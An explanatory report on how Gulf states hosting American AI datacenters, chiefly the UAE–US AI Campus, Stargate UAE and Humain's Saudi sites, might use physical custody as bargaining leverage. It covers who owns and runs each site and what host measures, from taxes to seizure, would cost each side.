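# Host-country custody of foreign AI datacenters as bargaining leverage

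## What does hosting a foreign AI datacenter mean, and why might it give a country bargaining power?

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The host country is the country where the datacenter is located. The home country is where the developer (the company that trains or runs the models) or the chip supplier is based, usually the United States. Most large datacenters serving American developers are in the United States, but in 2025 American and Gulf companies announced very large ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

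Hosting brings a country tax revenue, jobs and electricity sales. It also puts machines that a foreign company depends on where the host's police can seize them and its power company can cut their electricity. The host might therefore be able to win concessions by threatening to shut the site down or keep it. Nobody has reported a Gulf government making such a threat, but the possibility worries some people in the industry. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Dario Amodei wrote as head of the AI developer Anthropic, warns that some host governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters", meaning take them from their foreign owners.

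### What the site contains and what it does

The specialised chips that do the computing sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres high and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Air conditioning cannot cool machines packed that tightly, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside, which are large enough to show up in satellite pictures. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

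Compute, the processing capacity of the chips, is often measured by the power a site can draw. The 99 datacenters that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city, to over 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt), enough for San Diego. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80 percent of capital cost. The building is fairly cheap by comparison, but the chips cannot run without its power and cooling.

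Developers use a datacenter's computers to train models and to run them. During training, the computers process enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine the model's answers. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model. Running a model, which the industry calls inference, means using its trained weights to answer users' requests. Epoch AI explains that the trained model stays on the datacenter's servers, ready for requests. So a country that hosts a foreign datacenter running inference has a copy of somebody's model on its soil, whether or not it could read that copy.

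Training and inference tie a developer to a place in different ways. A big training run needs a great many chips working together, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises the concern that training clusters that are "costly and slow to reconstitute" could end up concentrated abroad. Inference should be easier to move if the developer has machines to spare. The Brookings paper describes inference as sensitive to delay and so better placed near users, but for chatbots the delay looks trivial. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while the model needs roughly ten seconds to write a long answer. A developer that lost a foreign inference site would therefore lose mostly capacity. It would feel the loss quickly because, as Anton Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions*,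 nobody can stockpile AI output the way a country fills an oil reserve.

### Why developers build abroad

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Companies that build elsewhere do so mainly to save time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt datacenter in ten countries and found that a one-year delay costs an American site roughly $550 million over its life. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, about $441 million. They estimate that a large project takes around 22 months to get from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

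Emirati officials can tell a state-owned utility to put an AI site first. An American developer has to deal with regulators, landowners and often several utilities, and some counties have moratoriums on new datacenters. Gulf sovereign wealth funds also have a lot of money to invest, and Brookings notes that several frontier developers rely on private capital.

The UAE's advantage is still small. In the model it is about 3.5 percent of a site's lifetime value, and the baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. Adding a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance puts the UAE slightly behind the United States. Before construction starts, then, a developer can choose Texas instead and lose little, so the host has to compete for its business. Once the site is running, replacing it could take another two years of building elsewhere. Any bargaining power a country gains from hosting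 therefore comes more from the finished site than from its location. Gulf sites are fast to build because governments can order utilities to connect them quickly, and the same authority lets governments have a site disconnected.

### Ownership, operation and custody

Several parties can share control of a datacenter, though people often talk as if only one party had it. Suppose a developer in San Francisco rents all the compute at a 500-megawatt datacenter in Ostria, an invented country.

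| Role | Who has it | What it confers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the building | A Dutch pension fund | Rent, and a say over who the tenants are |
| Ownership of the chips | A leasing company in New York | Legal title, and the right to sell or move the machines when the lease ends |
| Operation | A cloud company in Seattle | Passwords, software and the daily running of the machines |
| Physical custody | The government of Ostria | Power over the land, electricity, cables, entry and staff |

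The developer is in none of these rows. It has only a contract with the cloud company and its model on the machines.

Suppose the Ostrian government wants to shut the site down. It calls the power company, which cuts the supply. The diesel generators start, but their fuel has to come in on Ostrian roads. Police at the gate decide which engineers can enter. The Dutch fund and the two American companies can protest, sue or appeal to their own governments, but they have no police in Ostria to enforce their claims.

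Ostria has custody of the datacenter no matter who owns or operates it. If the San Francisco developer bought the building and the chips and ran everything itself, the substation would still be in Ostria. If an Ostrian state company owned the building and the chips instead, the government would have an owner's rights as well as custody, so it might be able to keep the machines without expropriating anyone. If a local firm also operated the site, the passwords would be in Ostria too. Ostria could even declare the site a data embassy, granting it legal immunity or foreign jurisdiction by agreement. That would limit what Ostria may lawfully do there, but the substation would remain in Ostria.

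One limit of custody is that stopping the machines is much easier than using them, since police can clear a building without being able to log in to its computers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a host does not automatically control the models that foreigners train on its territory, and that a model cut off from its developer soon falls behind newer versions.

The home country also has a claim to legal authority, because states may claim jurisdiction over their own companies wherever those companies work, as well as over what happens on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 datacenter projects outside the United States and identified American operators at 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by investment value. Its data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf announcements, and more than half of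 the projects had no identifiable operator. The paper also cautions that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates. In the Ostrian case, Washington could order the Seattle company to switch the machines off and Ostria could cut the power, so the site needs the consent of both governments to keep running.

### What counts as leverage

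Custody matters for bargaining only if it changes what happens when talks fail. Economists use the term "outside option" for what each side would be left with in that case. *Outside Options* (Muthoo 2009) describes an economist negotiating pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university must at least match that offer or lose the economist. Game Theory 101, a set of online lectures, explains that a party with a better outside option gets better terms because the other side has to concede enough to stop it from walking away.

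A host with custody of a foreign AI datacenter would bargain by acting on the other side's outside option, meaning what that side can expect if no deal is reached. Leverage here is the ability to worsen that option without doing too much harm to oneself.

In a hypothetical example, staying at the Ostrian site is worth 100 a year to the American companies there, treated as one party, before they pay the host anything. They now pay it 20 in taxes and power charges. If they could ship the chips home and earn 70 there, they would pay at most 30 in total to stay, because paying more would leave them with less than 70. Suppose instead that Ostria can keep the chips from leaving, so that if the companies left, they would have to rent scarce compute elsewhere and would net only 40. The most they would pay to stay rises from 30 to 60, because Ostria has made leaving worse for them without making the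 site more valuable.

The definition includes the words "at a tolerable cost" because a shutdown would also hurt Ostria. It would end the 20 that Ostria collects, and it could end the supply of new chips, which operators need because they replace this equipment every three to six years. If Ostria would lose too much, the companies may not believe the threat.

A host could demand money from a company, but it could also seek access to the newest models or a change in American policy. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could acquire "structural leverage" and use it in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make this dependence hard to undo.

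Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that compute offline. They compare such a host to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Their argument is an analogy; their financial model measures the returns on building a datacenter, not the harm from losing one. Leicht made a similar argument in 2025, when he thought the UAE might reach 5 to 10 percent of global compute if its chip deal with Washington went entirely to plan.

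CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points to an important weakness in the comparison between compute and oil. An oil state has the oil, but compute depends on chips, software, energy and datacenters together, and a Gulf host supplies only some of these. If the host applied pressure, the country that supplies the rest would apply pressure in return.

A host can also bargain without making threats. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes Gulf governments as hoping that cheap energy and large-scale computing together will make them more important to their partners. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes an open trade in which countries build secure datacenters for American developers in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. A host that offers land and power on these terms is selling something the developer wants.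 This differs from leverage through custody, in which the host threatens to take away what the developer already has.

### Denial, taking, diversion and attack

A host could threaten to deny compute or to take it. Denial means stopping the machines from working for the developer. The host needs no technical skill or use for the chips to do this, and it can restore access the next day if it gets what it wants. It can also hide the political motive. Leicht lists supposed energy shortages and necessary repairs among the ways a compute exporter might restrict supply.

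Taking means that the host keeps the machines and puts them to its own use or somebody else's. For that it needs people who can run them, and a model worth running. The developer loses its capacity and a rival may gain it, so taking is potentially the graver threat, but it is also harder to carry out and to reverse. Leicht calls embezzling imported chips "strategic suicide" in ordinary commercial times, since the host would lose its suppliers. He makes an exception for a serious escalation between the United States and China, when a host might change sides and bring its chips along. (The chips he had in mind were ones that G42, an Emirati company, would buy and run itself, so "taking" there would mean breaking the terms of the deal and not seizing a foreigner's property.)

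American officials have worried more about diversion, in which advanced chips sold to a Gulf buyer end up serving China. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Diversion depends on secrecy, whereas a government that wants concessions has to let Washington know what it might do. The two overlap only in Leicht's extreme case, where a host openly takes a site and hands its capacity to China.

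A third state can attack a datacenter, as Iran did in March 2026, when its drones struck two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. To a customer, the result may look much like denial by the host, since the machines stop either way. But the host is a victim of the attack and can't offer to stop it in exchange for concessions. Brookings also points out that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

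Such attacks probably weaken the host's bargaining position, because they make the site worth less to those it would bargain with. If the danger of war cut the value of staying in Ostria from 100 to 80, and the companies could still earn 40 elsewhere, the most they would pay to stay would fall from 60 to 40.

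## What is being built in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and who owns and runs it?

The largest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled it in May 2025. By early December 2026 builders had finished the first two buildings, but nobody had reported them in service. Saudi Arabia's plans are about as large, but construction is less advanced. In both countries, companies close to the state own or pay for much of what is being built, so the host often has some of an owner's rights as well as physical custody.

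### The Abu Dhabi campus

The campus came with an agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE wanted Nvidia's chips, and in return it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in datacenters in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a ten-square-mile campus with nuclear, solar and gas power, whose compute would go to American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and approved cloud providers.

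The same press release gives two accounts of who would run the campus. According to the main text, G42, the Emirati AI company, would build the campus, which would be operated in partnership with several American companies. But Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in his own statement that American companies would operate the datacenters. If G42's engineers help run the machines, they will have passwords too, and the Emirati side could do more than switch the machines off.

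Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Microsoft and the state investment company Mubadala both back it. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer, with $1.5 billion invested and a seat on the board. The Dutch pension fund in the Ostrian example could sue the government, but G42 would probably not sue over an order that Sheikh Tahnoun might have helped to draft.

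At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). No developer could connect a load that large without the government's help at every stage. But the UAE would have a lot of idle generating capacity if the tenants left.

Some of the investment goes from the UAE to the United States. Patel and colleagues found that G42's cloud business, Core42, was running a 10-megawatt datacenter in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State. The United States has custody of those sites in the same sense that the UAE has custody of the Abu Dhabi campus. They are far smaller than that campus, though the UAE has also promised the United States much larger investments.

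### Stargate UAE and its partners

The first phase of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which Reuters priced at $30 billion. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building datacenters in the United States.

G42 is funding the Abu Dhabi cluster, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. Khazna, a datacenter company majority-owned by G42, is constructing the buildings and already runs 29 other datacenters in the country. Nvidia supplies the chips. Oracle, SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco are working with G42 on the first phase. When the partners launched the project in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators, which fits Lutnick's version better than the department's.

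OpenAI is the site's best-known customer, but it may not be the only important one. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. If Emirati ministries come to depend on machines there, a shutdown aimed at OpenAI would affect them too, unless the host could cut off some customers and not others, which would require the operator's cooperation.

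The funding also affects the bargaining, because the UAE's own company, G42, is paying for Stargate UAE. In a typical dispute over a foreign investment, a foreign company pays for a project such as a mine and the government then changes the terms. If OpenAI left Stargate UAE, G42 would have a very expensive cluster and no anchor tenant. How much risk this shifts from the foreign companies to the UAE depends on how much OpenAI and Oracle have paid in advance and how long they have committed to stay, which the announcements don't cover.

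### Who holds title to the land, the buildings and the chips

Public documents give little detail about ownership. The Commerce Department's release does not name an owner for the land, the buildings or the chips. The Reuters report of September 2026, the most detailed account of the project, also does not name the owner of the chips.

The most likely owner of the land is the emirate of Abu Dhabi or a company it controls, but this is a guess. Ownership of the buildings is easier to infer. Khazna is building them, and Patel and colleagues describe it as G42's colocation arm. A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who usually bring their own machines, so Khazna probably owns the buildings and the cooling plant, and somebody else may own the machines inside.

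Bank of America estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a datacenter's capital cost. At that share, roughly $24 billion of Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost would be computing equipment.

Some chips in the UAE belong to G42. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, referring to clusters in the country "used and owned by G42". The embassy also says that Emirati companies and funds are buying American chips, and that the ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch from Nvidia had arrived. It does not say which building the chips went to.

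Patel and colleagues reported in May 2025 that G42 would have a guaranteed quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep 20 percent, or 100,000 chips, for its own cloud and datacenters, and the other 400,000 would go to American companies. Neither the quota nor the 20 percent share appears in the Commerce Department's release.

The quota covers the whole UAE, and Stargate UAE's first buildings are small beside it, so the figures don't show that Americans will own four-fifths of the site. Humain, the Saudi company discussed below, expects about 27,000 chips to need 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, would hold around 64,000 chips. G42's share for a single year could fill them with a third of its chips left over. This estimate is rough because chips of different generations draw different amounts of power.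 Patel and colleagues also expected American cloud companies to rent some of G42's chips, so Americans may use machines that an Emirati company owns.

Ownership affects how Abu Dhabi could keep machines from Microsoft. If Microsoft owned the machines in a data hall, the government would have to seize an American company's property, and Microsoft would have an expropriation claim against a state. If G42 owned them and leased them to Microsoft, G42 could stop honouring the lease, and Microsoft would instead have a contract dispute with a company. Microsoft would lose the same capacity either way. But G42 would have paid for the leased chips and would still need American suppliers to service and replace them, so the host's easier legal position would put more of its own money at risk.

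Ownership of G42 itself may change. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman, whom Hancock interviewed, thinks both G42 and Humain want American shareholders partly to protect their access to chips, which G42 can obtain without export licences only until 2027. A sale would put the builder of the campus under American control, and seizing its sites would then plainly be expropriation of a foreign owner.

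### How much is running, and what the war has changed

The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the opening was expected at the end of the year, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported the same in late October. The UAE Embassy's figure of 500 megawatts in 2026 conflicts with the other accounts.

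Khazna announced in December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before customers rely on them. As of 8 December, when Nagraj (2026) covered the announcement in *UAE–US AI Campus*, there was evidence of finished buildings but not of working compute. A threat to shut the campus down today would therefore put almost nothing that OpenAI uses at risk, and any leverage the campus offers lies mostly in the future.

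The later phases may be quite different from the 2025 model. Reuters spoke to six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, about a review that Emirati officials began soon after the first Iranian attacks. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of datacenters across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground, and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and another mentioned blast-resistant concrete with extra backup power and cooling.

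The first phase will go ahead at its current site with some added protection, according to two people briefed on the matter. Iran's armed forces named the site as a possible target in a video in April. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. These statements are compatible with the report, since the first phase could be on schedule while officials redesign the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what the changes would cost, and all its sources on the redesign spoke anonymously. The dispersal seems likely but is not settled.

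If the compute is spread out, the UAE will have custody of, say, ten sites instead of one. That would make the compute harder for Iran to destroy. It might also make it easier for the UAE to issue a limited threat, because the government could close one site for "maintenance" and leave nine running. The mountains in question are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers, so a tenant there might have to deal with a local government as well as with Abu Dhabi. Khazna already builds outside Abu Dhabi and is due to deliver a 100-megawatt AI datacenter in the emirate of Ajman.

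### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has put much of its effort into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set it up in May 2025. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes Humain as PIF-owned, while Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), from a small technology site, gives the state oil company Aramco a 49 percent stake. The Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco, so the difference does not matter for custody.

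Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of datacenters of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official data that Hancock cites. To meet its 2030 target, Humain would have to build about four times that 467-megawatt total in four years. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives the same total for early 2023, so the date is uncertain.

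Most of the big American names come from announcements. Patel and colleagues listed the first round in May 2025:

- up to 500 megawatts of equipment from the chip designer AMD, worth about $10 billion, and another 500 from Nvidia, over five years;
- a $5 billion accord with Amazon Web Services for an "AI Zone" that would run on Amazon's platforms;
- a memorandum with the chip company Qualcomm, which was explicitly non-binding.

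In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt datacenter that his AI company xAI would develop with Humain. Hancock counts xAI and Amazon among Humain's partnerships, but a partnership can be anything from a paid order to a publicity event.

The orders that have become more specific are much smaller. In October 2026 Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain planned to start installing chips in the last quarter of 2026 and to add Nvidia's next generation in 2027. The announcement gave no contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The 50 megawatts are still the clearest sign that an American company is preparing to use large amounts of Saudi-hosted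 compute.

Signed loans are firmer evidence of what is being built than partnerships. According to Nexithon Technologies, Humain, a state company, signed two on 8 November 2026 with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender. One, for up to $293 million, pays for Humain's own chips, which will draw about 25 megawatts. The other, for up to $373 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, forty times what those chips need. Nexithon Technologies reads the second loan as a bet that whoever controls the connection will set the terms for everyone who depends on it. It means commercial terms, but a government could also use the same substation to cut off a tenant's power.

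DataVolt, a Saudi datacenter developer, and Humain are building the first 100 megawatts of a 360-megawatt phase at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. The land terms are unusually clear, since Oxagon leases the site to DataVolt. MEED gives 2028 as the date for the first 100 megawatts. When Neom and DataVolt signed their original deal in February 2025, they expected 1.5 gigawatts by that year, about fifteen times as much. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to speed up the project and hopes to export compute from the site.

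The Oxagon site's first customer is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company with a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts the first operations in late 2027, slightly earlier than MEED does.

Two other Humain sites are at earlier stages. One is a 100-megawatt datacenter at Al-Saad in Riyadh, with an option to double it. Humain was still inviting bids in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), which put the contract at about $1 billion. The other is a 6-gigawatt campus for which Humain has picked an infrastructure contractor. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the contract as early contractor involvement, which normally means the builder joins while the client is still working out the design and price. The contract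 therefore doesn't show that construction of the 6 gigawatts has begun.

### The Saudi state as landlord

In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes Saudi Arabia as an emerging AI landlord that owns the building, supplies the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings chips, models and customers. He thinks this position is stronger than an oil exporter's because an oil buyer can switch sellers, but a tenant's data, model weights and customer relationships sit on the landlord's property and are expensive to move.

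This argument has some merit, but Marks's own account of the market weakens it. He calls inference "migratory and price sensitive", and he finds that announced training partnerships in Saudi Arabia are limited while inference contracts are much larger. The host's leverage is therefore weakest over inference, the business the kingdom already has, and strongest over large training runs, which it has mostly failed to attract so far. Marks attributes the shortage of training partly to unsettled law, such as the question of whose law governs a model that an American company trains on Saudi soil. He also attributes it partly to timing, since American labs have committed most of their training compute elsewhere through 2027.

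Humain is also no longer just a landlord, because it is borrowing to buy chips. Customers who use those chips bring only a model and some data, so they have less property to lose and the Saudi state has more.

Humain currently seems to need tenants more than they need it, so it is not yet in a position to dictate terms. It plans to use investment to help fill its datacenters. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund would back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi datacenters or to base staff in the country.

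Cheap electricity is also part of the offer, and it gives the state a less conspicuous way to demand more later. Marks cites a Saudi tariff for cloud computing of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of about 9. If the state raised its price to the American level, a 100-megawatt site at full load would pay roughly $37 million more a year, which is small beside the $3 billion that 100 megawatts would cost at Stargate UAE's price. A tariff rise alone could therefore extract some money from a tenant without driving it out. The state could also have a reason unrelated to bargaining, since Marks reports a projection that AI datacenters might use up to 11.6 percent of the kingdom's electricity by 2030, at which point the subsidy could become a burden on the budget.

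The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Undisclosed" means that the announcements and reports above do not settle the point.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Main user | Planned power | Running power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi (all phases) | Undisclosed; G42 is the builder | American companies, perhaps jointly with G42 | American cloud companies | 5 GW | None reported |
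| Stargate UAE (first phase of the campus) | Buildings probably Khazna; chips undisclosed | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | OpenAI; Emirati institutions | 1 GW | None reported; 200 MW in commissioning |
| Oxagon, Neom | Oxagon leases the land to DataVolt; chips undisclosed | DataVolt and Humain | Nebius, up to 50 MW (preliminary) | 1.5 GW | None; under construction |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | Humain | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 100 MW, option for 200 | None; at tender |
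| Humain's 6 GW campus | Humain | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 6 GW | None; early planning |
| Humain–xAI site | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | xAI | 500 MW | None reported |

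## What could a host government do to a datacenter, and what would the developer lose?

A host government can hurt a datacenter in many ways short of seizing it. The table below lists measures from mildest to harshest. Its entries are inferences from how datacenters work and what governments control, since there is no Gulf precedent.

| Measure | How fast it works | Can the host reverse it? | Can the host deny the motive? | Main cost to the host |
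|---|---|---|---|---|
| New taxes or fees | Months | Yes | Partly, since taxes change everywhere | Future projects go elsewhere |
| Delayed permits and visas | Weeks to months | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Easily | Its own AI plans slow down |
| Data or access orders | Days | Not once somebody has copied the data | Partly, by citing ordinary law | Customers' trust |
| Power rationing | Minutes to hours | Yes | Easily, if the site is large | Electricity sales and rent |
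| Closing network links | Minutes | Yes | For a few days, as a cable fault | Local users may lose service too |
| Shutdown | Hours | Yes, if nothing breaks | Briefly, as an emergency repair | All rent, and perhaps the supply of new chips |
| State managers | A day on paper, weeks in practice | Legally, yes | No, but it can call the step temporary | Help from foreign engineers and suppliers |
| Outright seizure | A day to take, longer to use | Rarely | No | Chip supply, lawsuits, other foreign investment |

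### Taxes, permits and data orders

A government can tax the compute within its borders, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. In their financial model, a 100-megawatt datacenter takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A 5 percent levy on that revenue would raise about $10 million a month. The operator would probably object but pay, because leaving would mean losing the remaining revenue of about $190 million a month.

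Companies choosing where to put their next datacenter would react differently. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by about 8.5 percent. If 5 percent less revenue lowers it by a similar amount, the levy would reduce a UAE site's value by more than twice its 3.5 percent advantage over the United States. The host would collect money from existing sites but lose future ones, which is a poor trade for the UAE because it has finished the buildings for only 4 percent of its campus.

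Even after a datacenter opens, new chips have to clear customs, foreign engineers need visas, and each new phase needs approval. A host government could delay any of these, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $178 million. If the cost scales with size, delaying the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE for three months would cost around $1.4 billion, but G42 would bear much of that loss. Refusing visas to American engineers at a running site would shift more of the burden to the foreign side.

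A data order is different because the host gains directly from it. The government might tell the operator to hand over customer records or let inspectors into the server halls. It could later withdraw the order, but its officials would still know what they had read. The developer would probably worry most about its model weights, whose exposure depends on the site's technical protections.

### Rationing, disconnection and shutdown

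A government could ration a datacenter's power to apply pressure without admitting it. Grid operators already ask large customers to use less when supply is tight, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest giving faster connections to datacenters that agree to such cuts. A developer that agrees gets power sooner but also gives the host a lawful reason to reduce it later.

A grid shortage would become a more believable excuse for cutting power as the campus grew. If the full 5 gigawatts would equal a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon reports they could, the first 200 megawatts would equal about 1 percent, and it would be odd for the grid to run short by exactly that much. At full size, a summer shortage would be quite plausible. Cutting power to a 200-megawatt site by a fifth would reduce revenue by about $80 million a month at the model's prices.

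The host government could cut the site's network links, which would immediately stop inference for foreign users, but the chips would stay on and the host could keep selling electricity. A training run might continue for a while because it exchanges most of its data inside the site, but the developer could no longer monitor it.

Cable faults are common enough that a government could pass off a deliberate cut as an accident. Four Red Sea cables failed in 2024, disrupting about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. The Houthis in Yemen still deny having cut them. But a fault at sea affects many customers. A government that wanted to disconnect only one tenant would have to act close to the site, where it is easier to check whether a fault was accidental.

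The host could shut the site down without cutting all of its power. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie model, said of air attacks that losing some of the chillers can take a datacenter fully offline (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A host that cut off the electricity or water to the chillers would get the same result without damaging the chillers. The host would be wise to warn the operator first, because sudden overheating could break machines that it was offering to give back.

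The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials are considering extra backup power and cooling for datacenters in case of Iranian attacks. This equipment would also help a tenant keep operating if the Emirati government cut off its utilities, until the fuel ran out.

### State managers and seizure

Under state management, the foreign company still owns the site, but the government appoints people to run it. In Ostria, the invented host country, the government could put an administrator in charge of the Seattle cloud company's local branch. The administrator could ask for the passwords, but the people who know them might be in Seattle and could lock the accounts instead.

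Abu Dhabi might not need an administrator. If G42 is helping to run the machines, according to one version of the 2025 announcement, its engineers could take over the Americans' duties through a change of contract, which would look much less dramatic than a government takeover.

Outright seizure also transfers ownership. At first, it would affect a developer that rents its compute much as a shutdown would, since the developer's models stop running either way. Over time, a seizure could be much worse, because the developer would have little hope of getting its capacity back, whether or not the chips worked for their new owner.

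Abu Dhabi's government may also soon have a stake in OpenAI, the company a shutdown would hurt. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, describes agreements between OpenAI and the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds from the region were reportedly also discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, a shutdown of Stargate UAE could lower the value of their shares, in addition to harming G42 and Emirati public services. These losses might discourage a government from ordering a shutdown, but they would not remove its power to order one.

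### What 100 megawatts is worth

The figure of nearly $200 million a month is an estimate of what the compute would earn if rented out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an Nvidia GB200 chip rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so each chip earns 730 × 0.7 × $10, or $5,110. A site would need about 39,000 chips to earn $200 million a month. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would earn nearly $400 million a month and the full gigawatt nearly $2 billion.

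This money goes to whoever sells the compute, which usually isn't the developer. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If its contract lets it stop paying for chips it can't use, its direct loss is the extra cost of replacing them. If it can't find replacements, it loses the work it would have done with the chips.

OpenAI's bills suggest that it pays much less than the model's price. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI, and its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year. If capacity averaged the midpoint of 1.25 gigawatts, OpenAI paid about $109 million a month for each 100 megawatts. If it pays a similar rate in Abu Dhabi and had to replace 200 megawatts there at the model's price, it would pay about $180 million a month more than it does now. The true gap may be smaller, since many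 of the chips it rented in 2025 were older and cheaper. It would be larger if OpenAI had paid for years of compute in advance.

The model allows about two years in both countries to get the first chips working, and another year to reach full capacity. Some American projects have been much faster. OpenAI had 147 megawatts powered up at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18 months.

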